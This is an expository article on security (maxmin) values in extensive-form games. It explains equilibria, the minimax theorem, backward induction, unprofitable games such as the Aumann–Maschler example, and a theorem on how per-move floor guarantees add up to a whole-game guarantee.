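# Security values in dynamic games: when a player can leave equilibrium safely, and how improvements at single moves add up

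## Game trees, strategies and the security value

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The participants are called players, even when they are firms or governments, and what each receives is called a payoff. Most game theorists try to predict how players will behave if each pursues its own interest competently. A player who would rather not rely on such a prediction can use a more cautious measure, the security value, which is the highest expected payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the others do.

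When all players choose once and simultaneously, the security value can be found with a table and some arithmetic. Games such as chess, poker and bargaining run over many moves, which raises two further questions. Suppose a player has prepared a strategy that forms part of an equilibrium, and the opponent blunders. Can the player abandon that strategy to exploit the blunder and still keep its guarantee? And if a player makes sure of doing well enough at every branch that play might reach, does that secure the value of the whole game? Answering either question requires defining what a strategy is in a game of several moves and what exactly the guarantee covers.

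### The game tree

The standard description of such a game is a tree. Its root is the starting position, each branch is a move, and each leaf is a way for the game to end. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so the tree holds 421 positions once both sides have moved (Forgó 2004, *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*). Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) estimate in *Multiagent Systems* that the full tree has around 10^150 positions.

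At every position except the leaves, either a player chooses the next move or a chance event, such as a card deal, determines it with known probabilities. Each leaf has one payoff per player. Once every player's behaviour is fixed, each leaf has a probability of being reached, and a player's expected payoff is the average of that player's payoffs weighted by those probabilities. In a zero-sum game the payoffs at each leaf add up to zero, so with two players one gains what the other loses and a single number per leaf is enough.

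Players do not always know where in the tree they are. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. At the start of a poker hand, for example, all the deals that give a player the same cards belong to one information set. The same moves must be available at every position in the set, since otherwise the player could use the legal moves to tell positions apart. A game has perfect information if every information set holds a single position, as in chess.

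Information sets also let a tree represent simultaneous choice. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, and one player wins a penny if the sides match and loses a penny if they do not. In the tree, one player moves first, but the second mover's two positions lie in one information set, so going second brings no advantage.

A subgame is a part of the tree that is itself a game. It begins at a position that is the only one in its information set, contains every position that can follow, and does not split any information set. In chess every position starts a subgame, while matching pennies has no subgame except the whole game.

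A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it once knew or did. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, define this by requiring that any two paths leading to the same information set of a player pass through the same earlier information sets of that player, in the same order, with the same move chosen at each. A bridge partnership treated as a single player lacks perfect recall, because it knows North's cards when North bids but no longer knows them when South bids.

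### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy specifies what a player will do at each of its information sets, including those that play will probably never reach. A pure strategy is deterministic. A player using a mixed strategy draws one pure strategy at random before the game and follows it throughout, while a player using a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each information set.

A behavioral strategy randomizes separately at each information set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioral strategy that produces the same probabilities over the endings, whatever the other players do, and vice versa. Without perfect recall, this equivalence can fail. Li and colleagues describe a team of two who must each name heads or tails without hearing the other, and who win if they agree. A mixed strategy can draw "both heads" or "both tails"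 with equal chance and win every time, while two separate coin flips agree only half the time. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) attributes the difference to memory, since players who follow one plan drawn in advance have to coordinate their moves across information sets. Under perfect recall, "strategy" can therefore mean a set of probabilities for the moves at each information set.

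A small game from Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrates the main notions of equilibrium. Player 1 chooses A or B. After A, player 2 chooses between (3, 8) and (8, 3), where the first number is player 1's payoff. After B, player 2 can end the game at (5, 5) or let player 1 choose between (2, 10) and (1, 0).

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against given strategies of the other players. If player 2 plans to take (3, 8) after A and to stop after B, player 1's best response is B, which earns 5 instead of 3.

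A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. In one equilibrium of this game, player 1 chooses A and would take (2, 10) if it got a second move, while player 2 takes (3, 8) after A and would pass the move back after B. Player 1 earns 3 and would earn 2 by switching to B. Player 2 earns 8 and would earn 3 by changing its move after A.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that equilibrium play does not reach. The game has another Nash equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect. In it, player 1 chooses B and threatens to pick (1, 0) if player 2 hands the move back, so player 2 stops at (5, 5). Neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. But if player 2 did hand the move back, player 1 would lose one unit of payoff by carrying out the threat, so its strategy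 is not a best response in that last subgame. Of the game's three Nash equilibria in pure strategies, only the one in which player 1 chooses A and would pick (2, 10) in the last subgame is subgame-perfect.

### The guarantee of a strategy and the security value

All of these notions take the other players' strategies as given. The security value does without them. Write σ for a strategy of the player, τ for the strategies of everybody else taken together, and u(σ, τ) for the player's expected payoff. The guarantee of σ is the lowest expected payoff it can yield over all behaviour of the others:

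g(σ) = min over τ of u(σ, τ).

The security value is the best guarantee that any strategy offers:

v = max over σ of g(σ) = max over σ of min over τ of u(σ, τ).

A security strategy is one whose guarantee equals v. Textbooks also call v the maxmin value or security level, and call a security strategy a maxmin strategy.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown interpret the order of "max" and "min" as if the player had to commit to a strategy first, and the others then chose the most harmful reply, knowing the strategy but not the outcome of its coin flips. The formula does not include the others' payoffs, so, as Li and colleagues observe, one may compute a player's security value as though the game were zero-sum even when it is not. Only the others' pure strategies need to be checked, because a randomised reply yields an average of what pure replies yield, and an average is never below the lowest value averaged.

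Matching pennies shows why the maximum has to run over randomised strategies. If the player who wins when the coins match can only choose heads or tails outright, its guarantee is −1 either way, because the opponent may show the other side. If it instead shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − 1 when the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2p when the opponent shows tails. The lower of the two is −|2p − 1|, which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0. Randomising therefore raises the security value from −1 to 0.

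The guarantee applies to the expected payoff, not to each play. A player who flips a fair coin still loses a penny half the time, but the opponent cannot make that happen more often.

Forgó analyzes a less symmetrical case, a penalty kick, using invented but plausible numbers for the goals a kicker scores in ten attempts. A kicker who always shoots to the same side can guarantee 5 goals, since the keeper will learn to dive that way, and one who always shoots down the middle can guarantee 3. A kicker who shoots left or right with probability 0.416 each and down the middle with probability 0.168 can guarantee about 7.2.

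### The minimax theorem

Swapping the order of commitment gives the minmax value, which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who knows their strategies and replies best:

min over τ of max over σ of u(σ, τ).

A player's minmax value is never lower than their security value, because choosing after seeing the others' strategies cannot be worse than choosing before. With pure strategies alone, it is often strictly higher. For matching pennies, *Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) gives a security value of −1, since a player who chooses first can always be outguessed, and a minmax value of 1, since a player who chooses second can always outguess the opponent.

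A table from the lecture notes *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* has a smaller gap. It lists the row player's payoffs.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Bottom | 6 | 2 | 1 |

With pure strategies the row player can guarantee 3, by choosing Top. If it knew the column in advance, it could always get at least 4. Randomisation closes this gap. A row player who chooses Top with probability 4/5 has an expected payoff of 3.6 against Left, 3.6 against Middle and 4.2 against Right, so it guarantees 3.6 on average. It cannot guarantee more, because a column player who chooses Left with probability 2/5 and Middle with probability 3/5 holds either row to an expected payoff of 3.6.

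In any finite two-player zero-sum game with randomised strategies, each player's security value equals its minmax value. The common number, from the first player's side, is the value of the game. This is the minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928) was the first to prove, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"). Émile Borel had already seen the importance of mixed strategies, but he tried to prove the equality and failed, and according to Forgó even doubted that it held. Historians still disagree about the proof. Forgó credits a fixed-point theorem, while Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, argues that von Neumann was not yet aware of that connection in 1928.

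John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which gives a shorter route to the minimax theorem than von Neumann's. Let w be player 1's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game. Player 2's strategy is a best response, so it makes player 1's payoff as low as possible given player 1's equilibrium strategy. That strategy therefore guarantees player 1 exactly w. No other strategy can guarantee more, because it would then earn more than w against player 2's equilibrium strategy, and player 1's equilibrium strategy would not be a best response. So w is player 1's security value, and its equilibrium strategy is a security strategy. The same argument applies to player 2.

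Conversely, if each player uses a security strategy, player 1 gets at least w and player 2 holds player 1 to at most w. The payoff is therefore exactly w, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. So in finite two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategies are exactly the security strategies.

The lecture notes *Strictly Competitive Games* point out that the players can therefore choose their equilibrium strategies independently, because any security strategy of one forms an equilibrium with any security strategy of the other. In games where interests partly coincide, two players who follow different equilibria can end up in none, and an equilibrium strategy need not be a security strategy. With three or more players, the equality of the two values can also fail, and only the inequality is certain.

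### Backward induction

In a game with perfect information, one can compute security values from the leaves upwards instead of comparing whole strategies. The security value of a position is the highest expected payoff that the player can guarantee from there on. At a leaf, it is the player's payoff. At one of the player's own positions, it is the largest value among the positions that a move can reach, and at an opponent's position it is the smallest. At a chance position, it is the average of these values, weighted by the probabilities of the moves.

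The procedure, known as backward induction, works because the player can always move to the position with the largest value and then secure that value, while a hostile opponent can always move to the position with the smallest value and keep the player from getting more.

Take a zero-sum game in which the opponent moves first and chooses Left or Right. After Left, the player can take 4 or let the opponent choose between 2 and 6. After Right, the player can take 5 or let the opponent choose between 4 and 9. All the numbers are payoffs to the player.

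| Position | Who moves | What the moves lead to | Security value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, player declined 4 | Opponent | 2 or 6 | 2 |
| Right, player declined 5 | Opponent | 4 or 9 | 4 |
| After Left | Player | 4 for sure, or a position worth 2 | 4 |
| After Right | Player | 5 for sure, or a position worth 4 | 5 |
| Start | Opponent | a position worth 4, or one worth 5 | 4 |

The value of the game is 4, and the definition in terms of whole strategies gives the same number. The player has four pure strategies. The two that take the sure 4 after Left guarantee 4, whatever they prescribe after Right, and the two that gamble after Left guarantee 2. Randomising cannot guarantee more than 4, because the opponent can go Left and then pick 2 if the player gambles.

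Taking the sure payoff on both sides guarantees 4 after Left and 5 after Right. It is therefore a subgame-maxmin strategy, meaning that it guarantees the security value of every position, not only the first. If the opponent makes the mistake of going Right, this strategy guarantees the player one unit more than the starting value of 4. If a fair coin made the opening choice instead of the opponent, the starting value would be 4.5, the average of 4 and 5.

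Backward induction visits each position once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The chess tree is far too large for this, but part of a tree is often irrelevant to the result. In the example, suppose we have found that Left is worth 4 and then see that the player can take a sure 5 after Right. We don't need to evaluate the gamble after Right, because a competent opponent will go Left whatever the gamble is worth. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, is standard in chess programs, and in the best case it reduces the effective number of moves per position to its square root.

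The procedure depends on the mover knowing its position. In the tree for matching pennies, with the player moving first and the opponent second, the procedure treats the opponent's two positions separately. At each one the opponent shows the side that does not match, so both positions get the value −1, and so does the start. The true security value is 0, because the opponent cannot tell the two positions apart and has to choose one side, or one mixture of the two, for both.

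## Equilibrium payoffs and guaranteed payoffs are different things

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does, because the minimax theorem implies that every equilibrium strategy is a security strategy. In other games, the equilibrium payoff may depend on the other players following their equilibrium strategies too, so one has to distinguish what a player earns when everyone follows the equilibrium, what its equilibrium strategy guarantees, and its security value.

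The guarantee of the equilibrium strategy cannot exceed the security value, which is by definition the highest guarantee available. The equilibrium payoff, in turn, cannot fall below the security value. Let σ\* be the player's equilibrium strategy, τ\* the equilibrium strategies of the others, and s a security strategy. Then

u(σ\*, τ\*) ≥ u(s, τ\*) ≥ v.

The first inequality holds because σ\* is a best response to τ\* and s is an available reply. The second holds because s guarantees at least v. The proof works for any number of players.

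In the game of Chicken, the equilibrium payoff, the payoff the equilibrium strategy guarantees, and the security value are three different numbers. Two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can swerve or go straight. With the payoffs in *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022), both get 0 if both swerve, and both get −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and earns −0.1 on average. The same strategy earns −1.9 on average against an opponent who always goes straight, so it guarantees only −1.9. A driver who always swerves never gets less than −1, and no other strategy guarantees as much, so the security value is −1.

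In Chicken, a driver has a reason to risk playing the equilibrium strategy, because the equilibrium payoff is higher than the payoff that cautious play guarantees. In some games the equilibrium payoff is no higher than the guaranteed one, so players don't have that reason.

### The Aumann–Maschler game

In *Value and Equilibrium*, Sorin (2022) discusses a small game that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler devised around 1970. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 simultaneously picks a column. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

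| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every cell one player would gain by switching. Suppose player 1 chooses T with probability p and player 2 chooses L with probability q. Player 1 earns 2q from T and 1 − q from B, and is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at q = 1/3. Player 2 earns 1 − p from L and p from R, which are equal at p = 1/2. So in the only equilibrium, player 1 plays T and B with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 plays L with probability 1/3 and R with probability 2/3. Player 1 earns 2/3 and player 2 earns 1/2.

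Player 1's equilibrium mixture earns 1 if player 2 chooses L but only 1/2 if player 2 chooses R, so it guarantees 1/2. Player 1 gets the best guarantee by making these two payoffs equal. Playing T with probability p earns 2p against L and 1 − p against R, and both equal 2/3 when p = 1/3. The mixture (1/3, 2/3) therefore guarantees 2/3, which is player 1's equilibrium payoff. It also earns 2/3 against an opponent who follows the equilibrium, since every strategy of player 1 does.

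The same is true of player 2, whose equilibrium mixture earns 2/3 against T and 1/3 against B, and so guarantees 1/3. Choosing each column with probability 1/2 earns 1/2 against either row, and therefore against player 1's equilibrium mixture.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium payoff | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Guarantee of the equilibrium strategy | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Security value | 2/3 | 1/2 |

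The security value equals the equilibrium payoff because player 1's security mixture earns the same amount, c, against both columns, and so also earns c against player 2's equilibrium mixture. Everything player 1 can do earns the equilibrium payoff against that mixture, so c must be the equilibrium payoff. The same argument works for larger tables if the equilibrium gives every move some probability and the player has a mixture that earns the same against every move of the opponent. In *A Discussion of Maximin*, Pruzhansky uses this result to defend security strategies.

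Player 1's equilibrium mixture depends only on player 2's payoffs, because it must make player 2 indifferent between the columns, while the security mixture depends only on player 1's payoffs. If the 2 in the top left cell became 20, the equilibrium mixture would remain (1/2, 1/2), but the security mixture would put only 1/21 on T.

### What to play there

John Harsanyi, who called games of this type "unprofitable", argued in the 1960s that rational players should use their security strategies in them. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, reproduce an example of his in which the risk is larger. The payoffs are (3, 1) and (0, 2) in the top row and (1, 4) and (2, 0) in the bottom row. In equilibrium, player 1 gets 3/2 and player 2 gets 8/5, and each can guarantee the same amount with a different mixed strategy. Player 1's equilibrium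 strategy, which puts 4/5 on the top row, gives player 1 only 0.4 if player 2 always picks the second column. Player 1 therefore risks getting less than 3/2 with no gain in equilibrium payoff.

Aumann and Maschler were less sure. Their article *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972) is mostly about games of several moves, where they doubted the standard advice to play security strategies. According to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), they did not know what to recommend in the small game, though security strategies seemed preferable to them. By 1985 Aumann was more certain, and found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

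The case for equilibrium is that if both players take Harsanyi's advice to use their security strategies, and each expects the other to do so, each has a reason to do something else. Player 1 puts 1/3 on T and player 2 puts 1/2 on L, which still pays them 2/3 and 1/2. But player 2 could then earn 2/3 by choosing L for certain, and player 1 could earn 1 by choosing T for certain. If both switch, they end up at T and L, with payoffs of 2 and 0. The equilibrium is the only recommendation in this game that neither player has a reason to ignore when each expects the other to follow it.

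This support is weak, though, because each player is indifferent among all its strategies and so has no positive reason to follow the equilibrium. Sorin concludes that no strong argument favours the equilibrium mixture when the game is played only once. A strong argument would require the equilibrium strategy to be the unique best reply.

If player 1 thinks player 2 will choose L with a probability above 1/3, its best move is T. If it thinks the probability is lower, its best move is B. At exactly 1/3, all its strategies tie. So the equilibrium mixture is never strictly the best choice, whatever player 1 believes about player 2. The same is true of the security mixture, but that mixture guarantees 2/3. Harsanyi seems to have the better argument for a player who has to choose once and cannot predict the opponent, but the advice is self-defeating, which is a real problem for a theorist who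 wants to describe what two players would do if both understood the game and each other. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, similarly made the choice depend on what the players are trying to achieve.

Experiments have not shown that either equilibrium or security strategies describe behaviour well. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) had people play two such games and found that neither strategy accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) had people play against a computer that followed its equilibrium strategy. In their unprofitable game, more of the subjects' play resembled the security strategy than the equilibrium strategy. In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, subjects chose the probabilities themselves, and their choices were far from both strategies. A model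 in which people make errors, but less often when an error would lower their payoff more, predicted the averages well.

### Ruling out spiteful opponents

A security strategy protects against everything the opponent could do, including moves that would hurt the opponent as much as the player. Ismail shows how odd the results can be. He starts from a game like the Aumann–Maschler one, in which the equilibrium payoffs are 3 and 4 and each player can guarantee its own. He then gives each player an extra move called "trick". A player who uses it gets 0, and the other player gets 0 if it also uses trick and loses a tiny amount otherwise. Trick is now the only strategy that guarantees 0, so the security values fall from 3 and 4 to 0 and the cautious recommendation is to play trick. The old equilibrium survives, because a player who switched to trick would hurt the other player but would itself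 get 0 instead of 3 or 4.

Ismail's remedy is to evaluate pairs of strategies as if they were non-binding agreements. A player's worst case under an agreement is the lowest payoff they can get by keeping it when the other player either keeps it too or breaks it in a way that raises their own payoff. *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2020) develops this idea into the optimin criterion. An agreement is an optimin point if no other agreement improves one player's worst case without lowering the other's.

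The remedy works less well on the trick game than Ismail suggests if players may randomise their deviations. The security strategies from the original game pay 3 and 4. The column player could earn 7 by switching to its first column. It could also play that column with a probability just above 4/7 and trick the rest of the time, which would still earn it more than 4. Ismail's rule therefore counts this mixed deviation as profitable, and it leaves the row player with about 1.7 instead of 3. No deviation from the old equilibrium is profitable, so the equilibrium keeps its full payoffs of 3 and 4 and beats the security strategies by Ismail's measure.

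Optimin does better in games where players gain from cooperating. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (Ismail, 2022) proves that for every Nash equilibrium there is an optimin point in which each player's worst case is at least its equilibrium payoff. Nobody can profitably deviate from an equilibrium, so each player's worst case there is its equilibrium payoff. Either the equilibrium is already an optimin point, or some agreement has better worst cases.

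Ismail's main illustration is a prisoner's dilemma played 100 times. In each round both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium both players always defect, for a total of 100 each. Suppose they agree instead on tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. He considers an opponent who breaks this agreement in the last round, which leaves the victim with 297. An opponent who also defects once earlier and cooperates in the next round still profits, earning 301 instead of the 300 from cooperating throughout, and leaves the victim with 296. A tit-for-tat player never ends up more than 5 points behind, because the opponent has to lose a round by 5 points before it can win another. So any deviation that earns the opponent more than 300 leaves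 the victim with more than 295.

Tit-for-tat also looks good by the stricter standard of what it guarantees against any behaviour. The security value of the 100 rounds is 100, because an opponent who always defects allows at most 1 per round. Tit-for-tat guarantees 99. The opponent can exploit it in the first round, but can do so again only after cooperating in some earlier round, which gives the tit-for-tat player 3 or 5. A player who gives up one guaranteed point can therefore earn up to 300. But the assurance of more than 295 depends on the opponent caring about its own payoff and having the payoffs the player thinks it has.

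### Allowing for some irrationality

Ganzfried's safe equilibrium allows for an opponent who may be rational or may be hostile. In the two-player version, each player i has its own ε between 0 and 1, and uses a strategy that minimises the other's payoff with probability ε and a best response with probability 1 − ε. A player who is confident of its own rationality can set its own ε to 0 and choose a positive ε for the opponent. Ganzfried notes that "irrational" may only mean that the opponent has a different estimate of the payoffs or has computed a different equilibrium.

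Such an equilibrium always exists. The proof splits each player into a hostile half and a rational half, which makes a four-player game, and then applies Nash's existence theorem. Finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no fast general method is known.

In Chicken, a driver is indifferent between swerving and going straight when the opponent goes straight with probability 0.1. Suppose the opponent is hostile with probability ε, in which case they always go straight, and is otherwise rational. If ε is below 0.1, the opponent can go straight just often enough when rational to bring the total probability up to 0.1, so swerving with probability 0.9 remains an equilibrium strategy. If ε is above 0.1, the opponent goes straight too often even if they always swerve when rational, so the driver should always swerve, which is the security strategy.

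In Ganzfried's other example, a defender chooses one of three targets to protect and an attacker chooses one to attack. The game is unprofitable for the defender, whose equilibrium payoff and security value are both about −0.96 but whose equilibrium mixture guarantees only about −3.06. That mixture is still the defender's safe-equilibrium strategy as long as the attacker's ε is below 0.314. Between 0.314 and 0.569 the defender uses a third mixture, which guarantees about −1.77, and above 0.569 it uses its security strategy. So, despite the name, a strategy in a safe equilibrium may guarantee far less than the security value.

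Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, instead make the guarantee a constraint. Their player has a prediction of the opponent's strategy, a weight w for how much it trusts the prediction, and a margin r for how much it is willing to risk. It considers only strategies that guarantee at least v − r, and chooses the one that earns the most if the opponent follows the prediction with probability w and otherwise plays a best response to the player's own strategy. With r = 0 the player must use a security strategy, and a larger r lets it act more on its expectations about the opponent.

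They test this on a five-move variant of rock-paper-scissors in which players share some interests. The security value is 0, and the security strategy plays each move with probability 1/5. If the opponent is predicted to play Rock, the best reply is Spock, which earns 1.5 if the prediction is right and can lose 1.5 if it is wrong. As r grows from 0 to 1.5, the player's strategy shifts continuously from equal probabilities to always playing Spock, whereas changes in w make it jump.

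Damer and Gini point out that a limit on losses can become meaningless when the players' interests are not opposed. Suppose that the opponent has a punishing move that leaves the player with the same terrible payoff whatever the player does. Then every strategy has the same guarantee, so the security value cannot distinguish a prudent strategy from a reckless one. The margin rules out nothing, and a player who relies on it alone will play a best response to the prediction. Ismail's complaint was also about the security value, which the trick move made too sensitive to a threat that the opponent would not carry out. The weight w helps in such cases because it makes the player consider what the opponent would want to do.

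### Cautious players in positive-sum games

By the inequality at the start of this section, a player's equilibrium payoff is never less than their security value. Cautious players may still earn as much as equilibrium players, because a security strategy often earns more than it guarantees. Hargreaves Heap and Seven studied how much more it earns in games where both players can gain. They asked whether people who treat every situation as zero-sum, and so always play security strategies, would harm themselves.

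In one of their symmetric games, each player has three moves and the equilibrium payoff is 5.75. The equilibrium strategy guarantees 2.5, while the security strategy guarantees 5.5. The table shows the average payoff for each type of player against each type of opponent.

| | Against an equilibrium player | Against a security player |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 5.75 | 5.625 |
| Security player | 5.75 | 6.125 |

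Two security players earn more against each other than two equilibrium players do. If both types are matched at random, security players earn more on average, whatever the proportions. A few security players could also enter a population of equilibrium players and spread, since they earn as much as everyone else against the majority and more when they meet each other, but equilibrium players could not spread this way among security players. These results assume that each player's rule is fixed. Two security strategies are not an equilibrium here, so an opponent who knew it faced a security player could earn more than 6.125.

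Even such an opponent does not always end up better off. Both players in the following game can use only pure strategies. The game is symmetric, so the table lists only a player's payoffs from each of its own moves.

| Own move | Other chooses x | Other chooses y | Other chooses z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose y, which gives each of them 5. The security strategy is z, which guarantees 4 and gives each player 6 if both use it. A player who knows the other will choose z does best by choosing x, which gives the first player 7 and the other 8. Ismail wrote in 2022 that security strategies can never make every player better off than a Nash equilibrium, but this game is a counterexample.

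Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in games with two moves per player, a pair of security strategies can never be better for both players than every equilibrium. It can be when one player has at least two moves and the other at least three, and the advantage survives small changes to the payoffs. Equilibrium does better in many other games, and across all symmetric games with three moves and strictly ranked outcomes, neither rule does better overall. These results show that one cannot condemn cautious play in general, which is a weaker claim than that it is a good idea in a given game.

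They also note that players may fail to coordinate when a game has several equilibria. In one of their examples, two equilibria give payoffs of (4, 2) and (3, 5), and players who aim at different equilibria both get 0. If each player picks one of the two at random, each gets 1.75 on average, although each could have guaranteed 2. Players can count on getting at least their security value from an equilibrium only if they all play the same one. A security strategy needs no such coordination, because its guarantee holds whatever the other players do.

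### Three players and the power to punish

In a finite two-player game where both players may randomise, a player's security value equals their minmax value, the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to. This follows from the minimax theorem even when the game is not zero-sum, because both values depend only on that player's payoffs. With three players, the two values can differ.

Suppose that player 1 chooses A or B, while players 2 and 3 each choose H or T. Player 1 gets 0 if it chooses A and the others play (H, H), or if it chooses B and the others play (T, T). Otherwise it gets 1. If player 1 chooses A with probability p, its expected payoff is 1 − p against (H, H) and p against (T, T), so the most it can guarantee is 1/2, by choosing A and B with equal probability.

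Now suppose the others commit first, with player 2 choosing H with probability a and player 3 independently choosing H with probability b. Player 1 earns 1 − ab from A and 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) from B, and picks the larger. To keep player 1's payoff low, the others need both ab and (1 − a)(1 − b) to be large. But their product is a(1 − a) times b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Player 1 can therefore always earn at least 3/4, and the others hold it to exactly 3/4 if both toss fair coins. The minmax value is thus 3/4, above the security value of 1/2.

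The gap arises because players 2 and 3 cannot coordinate their randomization. When player 1 commits first, they know which of A and B is more likely and can both target it. When players 2 and 3 commit first, they have to be unpredictable, and two independent coins disagree half the time, which leaves player 1 with 1 whatever it does. If they could see a common coin that player 1 could not, they would play (H, H) or (T, T) with equal chance and hold player 1 to 1/2. The security value would stay at 1/2, since players 2 and 3 can already minimize player 1's payoff with a pair of pure strategies when player 1 commits first.

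A player's equilibrium payoff is never below their minmax value, because in equilibrium the player best responds to the others' strategies. Player 1 therefore earns at least 3/4 in every equilibrium of this game, whatever the other two players want, even though it can guarantee only 1/2.

This matters when the same players meet repeatedly, because the threat of punishment keeps them to an arrangement. Roughly, under the folk theorem, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax value can arise in an equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game if the players are patient enough. If a player breaks the arrangement, the others hold it down to its minmax value for long enough to wipe out the gain. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) proves this for subgame-perfect equilibria when there are two players, or when the possible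 payoffs vary in enough directions that the others can be rewarded for carrying out the punishment. In the three-player game, independent opponents who share no secrets can push player 1's payoff down to 3/4 but no lower, so they could not make it accept an average of 0.6, although it cannot guarantee itself that much.

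## How gains at single moves add up to a guarantee

Backward induction finds security values by working from the leaves of the tree to its root. The same reasoning can check a proposed strategy one move at a time. The player gives every position a number and verifies that no single move lowers the number on average. In a finite game where everyone sees all past moves, a strategy that passes this check guarantees the player the number given to the starting position.

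### The accumulation theorem

Consider a finite game in which any number of players move one at a time and see every move. Fix a strategy σ for one player and treat all the others as opponents. Give each position x a floor w(x), a number the player commits not to fall below in expectation. Suppose the floors satisfy four conditions.

- At every end of the game, the floor is at most the player's payoff.
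- Where the player moves, the average floor of the next position, weighted by the probabilities in σ, is at least the current floor.
- Where chance moves, the same holds with the probabilities of the chance event.
- Where an opponent moves, every available move leads to a position whose floor is at least the current one.

Then σ guarantees at least w(start). From any other position x, it guarantees at least w(x).

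The proof works backwards from the ends of the game, where the player's payoff is at least the floor by assumption. Take any other position x, and suppose that σ earns at least the floor, on average, from every position one move later. If the player or chance moves at x, σ earns at least the average of the next floors, which is at least w(x). If an opponent moves, every position they can choose has a floor of at least w(x), so σ earns at least w(x) on average even if they randomise. Because the game is finite, repeating this step extends the guarantee back to the start.

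The condition on the ends is necessary because a floor could otherwise be higher than any payoff in the game. A floor of 100 at every position would satisfy the other three conditions, since it never changes. The condition on the player's own moves is necessary because a player can do as well as possible from every later position and still have given up value earlier. In the tree where the opponent first goes Left or Right, the player can respond to Left by taking 4 or by letting the opponent choose between 2 and 6. A player who declines the 4 can still secure the full value of the next position, but that value is only 2.

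The converse of the theorem also holds. For any strategy σ, let w(x) be the amount that σ guarantees from x onwards. Where the player or chance moves, w(x) is the average of the guarantees at the next positions, because the opponents see which position is reached and can choose the most harmful reply to each. Where an opponent moves, w(x) is the lowest of the next guarantees. So w satisfies all four conditions, and a strategy guarantees c exactly when some floor with w(start) = c satisfies them.

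### The same result as an exact sum

The backward proof shows that the expected payoff cannot fall below the floor, but not how far above it the payoff will be. For that, follow the floor along a single play of the game. Let x₀ be the start, x₁, x₂ and so on the positions that play passes through, and x_T the end. The total change in the floor is the sum of the changes at each move:

w(x_T) − w(x₀) = [w(x₁) − w(x₀)] + [w(x₂) − w(x₁)] + … + [w(x_T) − w(x_{T−1})].

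Define the one-step gain G(x) as the expected change in the floor at the move made from x. Adding the difference between the payoff and the final floor to both sides, and averaging over all plays that σ and the opponents' strategies τ can produce, gives

u(σ, τ) − w(x₀) = E[G(x₀) + G(x₁) + … + G(x_{T−1})] + E[payoff − w(x_T)].

This identity holds for any numbers w because it only rearranges terms. Under the four conditions, every one-step gain and the last term are at least zero, which gives a second proof of the theorem.

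For example, suppose the floors are the security values of the tree and the player accepts the sure payoff on both sides. If the opponent goes Right a quarter of the time, the player gets 4.25 on average. The floor changes only at the opponent's first move, where it rises from 4 to 5 with probability 1/4. The expected sum of one-step gains is therefore 0.25, which equals the average payoff of 4.25 minus the starting floor of 4.

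The identity also covers floors that nearly satisfy the conditions. If the floor never falls by more than δ on average at any move, and the game lasts at most n moves, the strategy still guarantees w(start) − nδ. The error in the guarantee therefore grows linearly with the maximum length of the game.

The result is well known for a single decision-maker facing only chance. *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (2019) proves it with an arbitrary function in place of the floor, in a setting where the player collects rewards along the way and later rewards count for less. The theorem also covers rewards along the way if one adds whatever the player has collected so far to both the floor and the final payoff.

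### When players move simultaneously

If the players at some position move simultaneously and then all see every move, the condition on the floor is weaker, because the opponents cannot react to the outcome of the player's randomisation. For every combination of opponents' moves, the average floor of the next position, over the player's mixture and any chance event, must be at least the current floor. Both proofs then work as before.

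A position can be written as a table with the player's moves as rows, the opponents' combinations of moves as columns, and the expected floor of the next position in each cell. The highest floor the position can have is the best guarantee the player can get by mixing rows. If the cells contain security values, this floor is the position's security value.

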